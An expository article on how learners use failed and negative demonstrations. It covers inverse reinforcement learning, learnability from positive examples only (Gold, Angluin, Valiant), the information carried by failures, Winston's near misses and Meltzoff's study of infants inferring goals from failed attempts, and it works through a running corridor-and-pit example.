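# Learning what to avoid from failed and negative demonstrations

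## What counts as a negative demonstration

Learning from negative demonstrations is a part of machine learning in which a robot or program learns a task partly from recordings of what it should not do, such as crashes, dropped objects, or runs that broke a rule. Most learning from examples uses only good ones. Xie, Li and Zhang note in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier methods often ignored failed demonstrations or filtered them out, because they are hard to combine with successful ones. Whether this wastes useful information depends on what a bad recording contains, and people use "bad" for several quite different kinds of recording.

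### A corridor with a pit

For example, a robot should travel along a corridor from cell 0 to cell 10. Cell 5 is a shallow pit. A robot that drives into it gets dented but can climb out on the far side and carry on. The robot can avoid the pit by stepping sideways at cell 4 onto a narrow ledge, following the ledge for two steps, and stepping back into the corridor at cell 6. This route takes 12 steps, compared with 10 for going straight through.

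The robot's *state* is its position, and its *actions* are moving forward, back and sideways. A *trajectory*, or *demonstration*, is a recorded sequence of states and the actions taken in them. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at cell 4, always move sideways".

*Reward* is a number attached to states and actions, and the robot should maximize its total. Suppose the robot earns 20 for reaching cell 10 and loses 1 per step. Then the way around earns 8 and the straight way earns 10, so something has to count against the pit. One option is a penalty *p* inside the reward, which lowers the straight way to 10 − *p* and makes the way around better once *p* exceeds 2. The other is a separate *cost*, where entering cell 5 adds 1 and the total must stay at zero. With a fixed penalty, a long enough detour still makes the pit the better route,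 but the limit on cost rules out the pit however long the detour is.

Two summaries of behavior come up constantly. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of measurable features φ and define a policy's *feature expectations* as

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big],$$

the expected total of each feature over a trajectory, where the discount γ makes later steps count for less. With γ set to 1 and the features "steps, arrivals, falls", the way around comes to (12, 1, 0) and the straight way to (10, 1, 1). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's value is just the weights times this vector, here (−1, 20, −*p*), and nothing else about the policy matters.

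The *visitation distribution* d(s,a) is finer, giving the share of time a policy spends on each state-action pair. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) define it with the same discounting in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. If we again ignore the discount, the ledge policy has d = 1/12 for "sideways at cell 4" and zero for every action in cell 5.

### Why good behavior leaves the reward open

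*Imitation learning* means learning a policy from demonstrations, without a given reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as learning from "proficient agents", which assumes good demonstrations and leaves no obvious place for failed ones. The most direct form, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) call behavioral cloning in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, copies the recorded action in each recorded state. A policy cloned from the ledge demonstrations steps sideways at cell 4. If the pit is moved to cell 7, the policy drives forward from cell 6 into it, because the demonstrations went forward there.

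*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the reward that would explain the demonstrated behavior. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast "how" the expert acts with "why". A learner that had worked out that falls are bad could cope with a pit that moves. In Abbeel and Ng's version, the expert is trying (perhaps without succeeding) to maximize a weighted sum of known features, and the learner looks for a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. If the two feature expectation vectors are within ε of each other, the learner's and expert's values differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length at most 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the expert's reward.

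A learner usually can't determine the demonstrator's reward from behavior alone. Ng and Russell, who first set out the inverse reinforcement learning problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), showed that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. Some of these rewards are trivial. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists the constant reward, under which every behavior is optimal, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), point to weights that are all zero.

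The sensible members cause more difficulty. Suppose the learner knows the weights on steps and arrival and has to infer only *p*, the penalty for the pit, from a hundred runs along the ledge. Those runs are optimal whether *p* is 2, 20 or two million. They set a lower bound on *p* but no upper bound, and a hundred more like them would not change that, because none of them enters the pit.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, work from an exact description of everything left open. A reward fits an optimal expert with policy $\pi_E$ if and only if one can write it as

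$$r = -\bar{B}^{\pi_E}\zeta + (E - \gamma P)V .$$

The term with V moves reward between states without changing which policy is best. For each action the expert never takes, ζ is a number, zero or more, that measures how much worse that action is than the expert's choice. The operator $\bar{B}^{\pi_E}$ blanks out the actions the expert does take. The expert's behavior fixes only the sign of ζ, and only a general bound on the size of rewards limits how large ζ can be. For "forward at cell 4", ζ equals *p* − 2.

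Even the floor of 2 depends on the assumption that whoever drove the robot picked the best route. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every inference of this kind needs a behavioral model, which is an assumed link between what people want and what they do. They also stress that the usual models are too simple to be right. If the driver took the ledge out of habit, the runs don't show that the pit is bad at all.

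### Five kinds of "bad data"

A *negative demonstration* is any demonstration marked as something not to imitate, whatever the reason. The mark makes it negative, not the content, so even deliberate crashing can serve as a positive demonstration. In an experiment by Abbeel and Ng, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that put avoiding collisions first and a "nasty" style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The collision feature was 0.0000 for the nice driving and 0.1167 for the nasty driving. When they gave the algorithm the nasty run as a model to follow, the learned policy scored 0.1332 on that feature, slightly higher than the demonstration.

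The learner still has to interpret a run's negative label, whose meaning depends on what the demonstrator was trying to do. Skalse and Abate's point about behavioral models applies here and is the main reason for separating the following cases.

In an honest *failed demonstration*, the demonstrator tries to succeed and does not. For example, the operator means to take the ledge, presses forward once too often at cell 4, lands in the pit and gives up. The tasks in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), such as standing a foam block on end and launching a ball into a basket, are easy to fail in this way. Such attempts usually come close to the target, so they also provide information about it. In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, a robot learned ping-pong from failed human attempts and became more reliable than any individual demonstrator.

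A staged failure, in which the operator drives into the pit on purpose to show the learner what a fall is, can look identical to an accidental one, step for step. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson observe that deliberate failures may be easier to produce than successes for some tasks, while accidental ones accumulate anyway when a person learns by trial and error. In the last few steps before an accidental fall, the operator was trying to get past the pit, whereas before a staged fall the operator was trying to drive into it. A learner that treats a staged fall as an attempt that nearly reached the goal therefore gets the operator's intention backwards.

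An *unsafe demonstration* is a negative demonstration that breaks a safety constraint, even if it completes the task. Suppose the robot drives straight through the pit, climbs out and reaches cell 10 in ten steps. With the penalty left out of the reward, this run earns 10, compared with 8 for the careful run, but it incurs a cost of 1 where the limit is zero. The reward doesn't reflect the violation, so sorting by reward puts this run at the top. Researchers have built datasets of such high-reward, high-cost runs.

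A clumsy demonstration reaches the goal without breaking any constraint. The robot goes back and forth at cell 2, then takes the ledge and arrives after 16 steps with a reward of 4. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) attributes this kind of shortfall to the individual actions, each off by a varying amount. Such a demonstration contains little to avoid and a fair amount to learn from. Kim and colleagues tested how much a learner could gain, using a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and ignored the rest. Their method keeps every reward under which each demonstrator falls short by no more than a declared amount. With one demonstrator, the truly optimal policy was still 0.389 short of optimal under the recovered reward. With twenty equally ignorant demonstrators, the gap was 0.043. For a standard maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled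 data, the gap only went from 0.564 to 0.550. Marking all twenty demonstrators as negative because they performed poorly would have taught the learner to avoid the shortcuts each of them used correctly.

The last case is the unlabeled recording. It could be a flawless run or any of the four kinds above, but without a label it doesn't meet the definition of a negative demonstration. Some methods are designed to detect the bad runs in an unlabeled set. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), two of them can handle a small number of poor runs but need most of the set to come from experts, since otherwise they can't identify the outliers.

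### The red light and the operating table

A driver runs a red light, hits nobody, and arrives early. Under the definitions, this demonstration is unsafe but not failed, because the driver arrived as intended. But whether it counts as unsafe depends on how the constraint is written. The run violates a constraint against running red lights but satisfies one against collisions, and under the second its speed makes it the best example in the set. "Unsafe" always means unsafe relative to a stated constraint, and a constraint defined by actual harm does not exclude reckless acts that happen to cause none.

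Suppose a surgeon carries out the correct procedure and the patient dies. The surgeon tried to succeed and did not, which meets half of the definition of a failed demonstration. The other half is that someone marks it as a failure, and it is unclear whether anyone should. A policy's value is its expected outcome, and one death is a single sample. If the correct procedure saves 95 patients in 100 and the alternative saves 80, the surgeon should operate the same way next time, even after one of the five deaths.

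A learner that sees every operation can identify the better procedure by comparing death rates, but one that sees only the deaths may not be able to. If a hospital performs the correct procedure 1,000 times with a 5% death rate, and the alternative 50 times with a 20% death rate, the file of deaths will hold about 50 cases of the correct procedure and 10 of the alternative. Labeling by outcome would make all 50 negative demonstrations, and a learner that avoided whatever appeared in the file would avoid the correct procedure. It is therefore safer to label a demonstration negative only if one wouldn't want the conduct repeated, given what the demonstrator could know at the time. Many real datasets still label by outcome because outcomes are much easier to check.

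### What a mark attaches to, and who makes it

A mark can apply to a whole trajectory. The honest failure in the corridor has five forward steps, and the successful run begins with the same first four. Marking the whole trajectory records that something in it went wrong, but not that the steps in cells 0 to 3 were fine.

Marking the step where the mistake happened gives the learner more information than marking the whole demonstration as failed. If the mark is on "forward at cell 4", it identifies the exact state-action pair to keep out of the learner's visitation distribution. But somebody has to find the step, and it is often earlier than the visible failure. If the robot had been going too fast to turn since cell 2, the mark at cell 4 is in the wrong place.

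The third possibility is a comparison: run A was better than run B. With a reward linear in features this says

$$w \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B) > 0 .$$

The difference in features between the ledge run and the straight run is (2, 0, −1), and the inequality simplifies to *p* > 2. Comparing two runs doesn't make either one negative, since both might be excellent or both might be falls.

The demonstrator, an onlooker, a sensor or a supervisor can mark a demonstration as negative. Only the demonstrator can reliably tell a failed attempt from a deliberate failure. An onlooker sees the outcome and has to guess the purpose. A sensor can monitor continuously but detects only the kind of failure it was installed to detect. A supervisor who takes over the controls marks that moment without writing anything down. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* gives part of the supervisor's job to a discriminator, a classifier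 trained to tell two sets of data apart, which predicts failures using a threshold that adapts to the person's preferences during the run. Some methods require more than a mark. Grollman and Billard's technique for learning from failed demonstrations, for example, needed people to sort the failures by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it.

### The question, stated exactly

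D⁺ denotes the safe demonstrations and D⁻ the negative ones. The set of rewards compatible with both D⁺ and D⁻ is no larger than the set compatible with D⁺ alone. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general reason to hope that adding D⁻ helps, because different sources of data may carry complementary information about the reward and so remove some of the ambiguity. Which rewards does D⁻ rule out that D⁺ alone does not, and does ruling them out change what the learner would do anywhere?

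In the corridor example, whether a bad run counts as a negative demonstration depends on the information that comes with it. The ledge runs imply *p* ≥ 2 if we assume the operator is optimal. We then add one run through the pit.

The same run can show that the pit is worse than the learner thought or that it is less bad, depending on the label that comes with it. If the label is only "worse than the others", the learner gets *p* > 2 instead of *p* ≥ 2. This rules out ties, and therefore the constant reward, but adds almost no information about the pit. If the label is "worse by at least 5", then 8 − (10 − *p*) ≥ 5, so *p* ≥ 7. Kim and colleagues add information about such gaps to their method as further linear constraints. If the run instead comes from a second driver known to be *at most* 5 worse than the best, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound, *p* ≤ 7. Poiani and colleagues study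 this last case. They find that a weaker demonstrator narrows the set of possible rewards only through actions it takes and the expert doesn't, and only if its shortfall is small enough to be informative.

None of this makes a difference at cell 4 in the current corridor, because the robot takes the ledge in every case. It would matter if the ledge were closed and the only other way around added six steps. The bound *p* ≥ 7 would then be enough for a learner to choose the long way, but *p* ≥ 2 would not settle the choice.

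The bare mark is more useful when the learner doesn't assume that the operator is optimal. A learner who knows only that the ledge runs were safe, and not whether the driver had a reason for them, can't derive even the floor of 2. Being told that "the run through the pit was worse" gives that learner the floor directly. My guess isn't enough to support a general rule, but the arithmetic suggests that negative demonstrations are most useful when the learner has the least trust in the good demonstrator.

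Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps only if the true reward stays in the set. Kim and colleagues have to assume that it does, and the assumption would fail if a patient's death were wrongly labeled a surgical error. Comparisons also need to account for the amount of data, because any extra recording adds coverage, whether it shows good or bad behavior. To show that negative runs teach a method something particular, the method would have to do better with fifty safe and fifty negative runs than with a hundred safe runs, not just better than with fifty safe ones.

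## What safe examples alone can teach

Suppose the learner only has to work out which cells of the corridor are safe. Call the true set of safe cells K. A learner given *positive examples only* sees only members of K. A learner given *both kinds* also sees cells outside K, with each example labeled safe or unsafe. The learner starts with a *class*, a list of all the sets that K might be. If the class consists of "cells 0 to 4" and "cells 6 to 10", one safe visit to cell 2 shows that K is "cells 0 to 4". If the class consists of "cells 0 to 4" and "cells 0 to 10", that visit fits both sets. If K is the smaller set, every safe visit fits both, so safe visits can never rule out the larger one.

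### An endless corridor

In 1967 E. Mark Gold proved that even a learner with unlimited time and data can fail because of this difficulty. Gold studied grammar, so his sets contained the strings of a language, but they could equally contain cells. The learner receives members of K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every member eventually appears. After each example, the learner guesses a set from the class. It *identifies K in the limit* if every guess from some point on is K, whether or not it can tell that it has reached that point. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) restates Gold's best-known result, that no learner can identify, from positive examples, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one.

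To see why, take a corridor that starts at cell 1 and never ends. Either only the first *n* cells are safe, for some *n*, or all of them are. To defeat a given learner, an adversary shows it cell 1 repeatedly. If only cell 1 were safe, this would be a complete presentation of K, so a learner that works must eventually guess "only cell 1". The adversary then adds cell 2 and repeats both cells until the learner guesses "cells 1 and 2", then adds cell 3, and so on forever. Every cell eventually appears, so this is a complete presentation of the corridor in which all cells are safe, but the learner keeps returning to finite guesses and never settles on the right one. Gold's class contains all of these sets and more, so it is at least as hard to learn.

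Labels remove the problem. Gold's companion theorem, recalled in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), states that a learner who sees every cell with its label can identify any countable class. The learner goes down the list of candidates and stays with the first one that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of K, the correct one, disagrees with K about some cell and is ruled out once that cell's label appears. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains why the same procedure fails without labels. If a candidate ahead of K contains all of K and something extra, every positive example fits it, so the learner never moves past it to K.

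Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly when positive examples suffice. Every set L in the class needs a *tell-tale*, a finite subset T of L such that no other set in the class contains T and lies inside L:

$$T_L \subseteq L' \subseteq L \;\Longrightarrow\; L' = L .$$

Once the tell-tale has appeared, the learner can guess L without the risk that the true set is smaller. The endless safe corridor has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its cells also lies within the first *n* cells for some *n*.

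Now suppose the endless corridor contains exactly one pit. None of the candidate safe sets contains another, so Angluin's condition holds, and the learner succeeds by always guessing that the pit is the lowest-numbered cell it hasn't seen. This works only if the learner already knows there is a pit. If "no pit" is also a candidate, identification becomes impossible, because any finite number of safe visits fits both "no pit" and "a pit further on".

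Li and colleagues point out that even then, no learner can locate the pit if the data may include a single wrong example, such as a visit to the pit recorded as safe. They also study pairs of cells in which exactly one cell is safe, with no indication of which. Every correct pair contains the pit, so the learner can find it by looking for the cell that keeps recurring, even if a finite number of pairs are corrupted. For other classes, pairs are less useful than positive examples. If K is either A or B, and A and B have no members in common, one positive example identifies K, but an adversary can pair members of A with members of B forever without revealing which one is K.

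Gold's theorem is often cited in arguments about how children learn grammar, which they seem to do with little correction. Johnson (2004) describes the argument that if children get no negative evidence, something innate must keep them from adopting too permissive a grammar. He adds that views differ about what the theorem shows. Gold's test is strict because the learner must identify the target exactly, even when the examples come in the worst possible order. But his setting is also easier for the learner in one way, because every safe cell eventually appears and a cell that never appears must therefore be unsafe. A driver who always takes the ledge leaves most safe states unvisited, so a learner can't conclude that unvisited states are dangerous.

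### The tightest fit

Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning asks for less. Examples come from a fixed probability distribution D, and the learner only has to be approximately right most of the time. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, set out the version with positive examples only. The learner sees independent examples from the safe part of D and must output a set *h* such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

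$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[x \text{ is in exactly one of } h \text{ and } K\big] \le \varepsilon .$$

The error is measured over all of D, including the unsafe cases missing from the training data. A learner that calls everything safe fits every positive sample but can still be wrong most of the time. Valiant remarked that it is reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but perhaps not those of non-elephants.

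The cautious strategy is to output the *closure* of the sample S, the intersection of every set in the class H that contains it:

$$\mathrm{clos}(S) = \bigcap_{h \in H,\; S \subseteq h} h .$$

If K is in the class, everything in the closure must be safe. This tightest-fit learner can reject some safe cases, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

It works well for rectangles. Suppose a gripper holds an object safely when its speed lies between two unknown limits and its load lies between two others. The safe set is then a rectangle, and the closure of the sample is the smallest box around it. The learner can only err in the margin between the box and the true rectangle. Mark off a strip along the inside of each of the four sides, each containing a share ε/4 of the safe cases. If at least one example falls in every strip, the total error is at most ε. The chance that *n* examples miss some strip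 is at most

$$4\,(1-\varepsilon/4)^n \le 4e^{-n\varepsilon/4}.$$

For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, 351 safe grips are enough, and nobody has to drop anything.

B. K. Natarajan studied learners of this one-sided kind in 1987. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) gives his theorem that a class is learnable without false positives exactly when it has finite *VC dimension* and is "minimally consistent", meaning roughly that there is always a smallest set that fits the examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that sets in the class can split into safe and unsafe in every possible way. It is 4 for axis-aligned rectangles in the plane.

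The method fails after a small change to the gripper. Suppose the safe speed limit falls as the load rises, so the boundary is a slanted line in an unknown position. Lines are simpler than rectangles, with a VC dimension of 3, and a learner that sees both drops and safe grips can find the line easily. But the closure is now the intersection of all half-planes that contain the sample, which is a polygon. Ben-David and colleagues recall the classical condition that learning from positives alone requires the class of all finite intersections to have finite VC dimension. Polygons don't satisfy this condition, because a polygon can pick out any subset of points on a circle.

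The reason is easy to picture. Let all the safe grips seen so far lie on a circle in the speed-load plane. For every unseen point on the circle, some line separates it from all the points in the sample. A learner that calls unseen points safe may be wrong about one point that comes up half the time. A learner that calls them unsafe may be wrong about thousands of points that are all fine. Positive examples alone can't distinguish these situations. (Methods that add unlabeled data to the positives get some information about the rest of D.)

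Sometimes the learner has to return a member of the class, and the closure isn't one. A controller may accept only a straight-line limit, for example. Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2026 that learning is then possible exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and every sample has a list of fitting sets, of bounded length, in which any given point outside the closure appears only rarely. The learner picks from the list at random and so is seldom wrong about any particular point. This result refutes Natarajan's conjecture that his own condition would also cover learners allowed to err on both sides. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, construct a class for which the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a learner can succeed without randomness. Such a class needs an enormous domain. On any countable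 domain, an ordinary combinatorial condition determines whether such a learner exists.

### One failure at cell 5

In the original corridor, the robot safely visited cells 0–4 and, by way of the ledge, cells 6–10. If the learner assumes that the safe cells form a single unbroken interval, the tightest interval around these visits is 0–10, which includes the pit at cell 5. The guarantee against false positives fails here because it assumes that the true safe set is in the learner's class, and it isn't. More safe visits won't reveal this, since they all fit inside the same interval. A single failure at cell 5 would reveal it, because no interval contains cells 4 and 6 but leaves out cell 5.

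The obvious fix is a richer class, in which the safe set can be either one interval or two. Suppose the robot has visited only cells 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. The gap could now lie between any two neighboring visits, so the closure contains only those five cells. This keeps the learner from calling the pit safe, but also from generalizing to any unvisited cell.

If the learner also sees a failure at cell 5, the gap must lie between cells 4 and 6, so cells 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9 must be safe too. This one failure doubles the number of cells the learner can rely on, from five to ten. This benefit of negative demonstrations is easy to overlook, because one expects a failure to make a learner more careful. It still depends on the assumption that there is at most one gap. If there could be any number of gaps, a failure at cell 5 would imply nothing about cell 7.

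A learner could also ask someone whether cell 5 is safe. Valiant's original model allowed such *membership queries*, and *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) places that model strictly between learning from positive examples alone and learning from both positive and negative examples. The queries make some classes learnable that otherwise would not be. In a real corridor, though, someone has to know the answer, and the only way to find out may be to drive into the cell.

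### What one outcome is worth

The theorems above concern what is possible at all, but we can also calculate how much the learner finds out from a single trip. Suppose a path crosses 10 cells, each independently hazardous with probability 0.01. The robot gets through if none is hazardous, and the learner sees only whether it did. The information in an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability. Since the hazards determine the outcome, this number also measures how much the outcome changes the learner's beliefs about the hazards.

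The robot completes the trip safely with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, so observing a safe trip provides 0.145 bits of information. Observing a failure, which has probability 0.096, provides 3.39 bits.

| Situation | Safe trip | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unknown cells, hazard probability 0.01 | 0.145 bits | 3.39 bits |
| Same, but the learner already knows that 9 cells are safe | 0.0145 bits | 6.64 bits |
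| 10 unknown cells, hazard probability 0.1 | 1.52 bits | 0.62 bits |

In the last row most trips fail, so a safe trip gives the learner more information than a failed one. The two outcomes carry equal information when half of all trips fail, which happens at a hazard probability of about 6.7% per cell. Negative demonstrations are therefore more informative only where failure is rare, as it presumably is in most places where people already let robots work.

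A failure can carry many bits of information without showing which cell is hazardous. A safe trip shows that all ten cells are safe, whereas a failure shows only that at least one is not. After a failure, each cell's probability of being hazardous rises from 1% to about 10.5%, and total uncertainty about the ten cells rises from 0.81 bits to 3.69. The failure becomes much more useful once other trips have cleared nine of the cells, because it then identifies the tenth as the hazard. Safe demonstrations and failures are therefore more useful together than either kind alone would suggest.

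The reasoning so far assumes that nobody chose the path for its outcome, but a teacher who knows where the hazards are does choose it that way. Suppose two routes have ten cells each and share none. The teacher takes the first route whenever it is safe, and takes the second only if the first is hazardous and the second is safe. A learner that knows this and sees the teacher take the second route gains 3.53 bits. That includes everything it would have learned from a failure on the first route, without anyone having to fail. The ledge runs in the corridor gave a minimum for the pit's penalty by the same reasoning, which depends on the same trust in the demonstrator.

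Staged failures cause the opposite problem by making hazards look too common. Suppose the true hazard rate is 1% per cell, and a researcher assembles a dataset of 50 safe trips and 50 deliberate falls over ten-cell paths. Each fall still shows that its path contains a hazard, but a learner that also estimates the hazard rate from the dataset will get 6.7% per cell and may avoid good routes as a result.

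### People, and Winston's near misses

In 1952, the psychologist Carl Hovland used information theory to examine why earlier experimenters had found that people learned little from negative instances. He showed that this result did not necessarily reflect a limit on human learning, because in the usual experiments a negative instance ruled out far fewer possible concepts than a positive one.

Suppose cards vary in four features, each with three possible values, and a concept fixes two of the features, such as "red and square". There are 54 such concepts. Seeing one card that fits the concept narrows them to 6, which gives 3.17 bits of information, while seeing one that doesn't fit leaves 48 and gives 0.17 bits. Two well-chosen positive cards are enough to identify the concept, but with only negative cards it takes at least nine. The arithmetic is the same as in the corridor, with the roles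 reversed because positive cases are the rare ones here.

In *The relative effectiveness of positive and negative information feedback* (1970), college students worked out a concept using one of two kinds of feedback. Some heard "right" after correct answers and nothing after wrong ones, while the others heard "wrong" after wrong answers and nothing after correct ones. A student who understood the feedback rule could also learn from silence, so in principle both groups could tell whether each answer was correct. The experimenters controlled how often each group got a comment and expected no difference, but the students who heard only "wrong" did significantly better. This suggests that people are better at using an explicit "wrong" than an explicit "right", though an experiment with college students and a puzzle is weak evidence about demonstrations in general.

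Negative examples also differ in how much they help. Patrick Winston's 1970 doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, describes programs that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. Winston relied on the *near miss*, a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single respect. *A Blocks World Learning Example* summarizes the procedure in three steps. The program takes one known instance as its definition, loosens the definition to include other instances, and tightens it to exclude near misses.

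The standard example is an arch, two upright blocks with a third lying across them. Suppose we show the program an arch and then a near miss in which the uprights touch. Nothing else has changed, so the gap must matter, and the program adds a rule that the uprights must not touch. In a second near miss, the top block lies on the ground, and the program adds a rule that the uprights must support it. A random pile of blocks is also not an arch, but it differs from one in so many ways that the program couldn't identify which differences mattered. A near miss corresponds to the corridor trip with nine cells already cleared.

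Even a near miss, which isolates the feature that matters, doesn't show how far to generalize. A recitation from MIT OpenCourseWare discusses a program that has seen only blue lamps as examples and then gets a red one, otherwise identical, as a near miss. The program can now either *require* blue or *forbid* red. Both rules fit the data, but only the second allows a green lamp.

The method also needs a teacher who changes one thing at a time, or a way to make such examples by editing good ones. Schoolteachers can arrange this more easily than roboticists can, because accidental robot failures aren't controlled in this way. Tennyson, in *Effects of negative instances in concept acquisition using a verbal learning task*, taught adverbs to 260 seventh-graders with positive and negative instances. He varied how similar the instances were in irrelevant attributes to try to produce particular errors,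 such as overgeneralization, where a student accepts words that aren't adverbs. He then removed the negative instances from a second task to see what they had contributed.

### Finding a safe route and checking one

A learner may not need to know the whole of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan study *generation*, where the learner must, from some point on, produce a new member of K at every step, without having to identify K. They assume that every candidate set is infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new members. Their main theorem is that one algorithm can do this from positive examples for every countable list of such sets, including lists for which Gold's and Angluin's results rule out identifying K.

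In their introductory example, K is an unknown arithmetic progression of whole numbers, which may extend in one direction or both. No learner can identify K in the limit. But a learner that has seen 3 and 7 can infer that K contains 11, 15, 19 and so on, because every progression containing 3 and 7 also contains these numbers. The numbers that all such progressions share are the closure of the two examples, and the learner can keep producing new members of K from it forever.

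For many classes the closure contains nothing new, so the algorithm has to output something that might be wrong. At step *t* it takes the first *t* sets on its list and keeps those that contain all the examples so far. One of these sets is *critical* if it lies inside every earlier set that was kept. The algorithm outputs a new member of the last critical set. At some point K becomes critical and remains so. Every critical set further down the list lies inside K, so from then on every output is correct, although the algorithm never identifies K.

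Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, note that the definition gives up breadth, since it lets a learner leave out some members of K permanently. It also allows any finite number of early mistakes. In the endless corridor with at most one pit, a learner can satisfy the definition by naming higher and higher cells, because it will eventually be past the pit, though it may name the pit on the way. That mistake would be tolerable in a program that writes sentences, but a robot may be unable to continue after its first mistake.

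Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, ask when a learner can *certify* its output. A certificate is sound only if everything the learner proposes to generate belongs to every candidate language that fits the data. They prove that certification is strictly harder than generating correctly, and also harder than settling on a fixed set of correct outputs. In an endless corridor with at most one pit, safe visits never allow a certificate, because any unvisited cell could still be the pit. A single recorded fall locates the pit, so the learner can then certify every other cell. Earlier work had shown that if a teacher picks the examples, one per language is enough for plain generation from any countable collection, but Mansouri and colleagues construct collections where certification needs arbitrarily large sets of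 examples.

Checking another's output is harder than producing one's own. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model a language model as a set G of possible outputs and the true statements as a set K. A *hallucination* is an output in G that is not in K. The detector receives the members of K one by one, can test whether any given statement is in G, and must eventually decide correctly whether G lies entirely inside K. They prove that a detector that learns only from true statements can succeed exactly when it could also identify K, so all the obstacles to identification that Gold and Angluin found also apply to detection.

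In the straightforward half of the proof, a learner that can identify K detects hallucinations by checking more and more of G against its current guess. The other half turns a detector into an identifier, which treats each candidate set as a language model's output and runs the detector on it. Positive examples eventually eliminate every candidate that lacks some member of K, and the detector eliminates those that contain K and something extra, so the first remaining candidate on the list is K.

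If the detector also receives false statements labeled as such, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. The detector declares a hallucination if G contains any statement labeled "false". Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training with human feedback, but the support is weaker than it may seem because their detector doesn't generalize. It works only because every false statement eventually appears with its label. With a finite list, it misses every error that isn't on the list. They leave open how many negative examples a useful detector needs and whether it can cope with wrong labels.

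The same contrast between producing and checking appears when the learner can ask questions about K. According to *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025), a learner that may keep asking whether particular strings belong to K can identify K within any countable collection, and could therefore check outputs against it. However, a finite number of such questions does not expand the range of collections a learner can generate from.

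## Inferring the intended goal from a failed attempt

A fall at cell 5, treated as a labeled example, marks that cell as unsafe. If the operator was trying to reach a particular cell, the run also contains information about which one. The *intended goal* is the state the demonstrator was trying to bring about. It differs from the *outcome*, which is the state the run ended in, and from the *movements* that led there. In the honest failure in the corridor, the movements are five steps forward, the outcome is a robot in the pit, and the goal is cell 10. A learner that copies either the movements or the outcome ends up in the pit.

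The learner can't see the goal *g* and has to infer it from the recorded run τ, for which Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid g)\,P(g).$$

P(*g*) is the probability of the goal *g* before the learner sees the run τ, and P(τ | *g*) is how likely a person with that goal is to produce that run, mistakes included. If the learner assumes that demonstrators never make mistakes, P(τ | *g*) is zero for any goal the person missed, so a failed run rules out the true goal. The learner therefore needs a model of how people make mistakes. It also has to assume that the person was trying, that the goal stayed the same from one attempt to the next, and that the true goal is among the candidates.

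### Five toys and a pair of pincers

Researchers who study learning from failure often cite Meltzoff's (1995) *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, which tested forty 18-month-olds on five objects built in the laboratory, so that no child could have seen them before. The objects were a dumbbell that pulls apart, a box with a recessed button and a stick to press it, a nylon loop and a prong to hang it on, a string of beads and a cylinder to drop it into, and a plastic square with a hole that fits over a peg.

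Ten children saw an adult complete each act three times. Another ten saw the adult try and fail three times. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell, then the other, then the first again. The stick came down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. He used no words or facial expressions to indicate failure, and these children never saw a finished act. In one control group the adult handled the objects for the same length of time without attempting the acts, and in the other he simply handed them over. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

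The children who had seen only failures completed 40 of 50 acts, compared with 38 of 50 for those who had seen successes. The control groups completed 10 and 12. The children who had seen failures didn't seem to find the acts by trial and error, since they took 5.1 seconds on average, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by those who had seen successes. The square was the hardest object for both demonstration groups, apparently because fitting it over the peg strained the children's dexterity.

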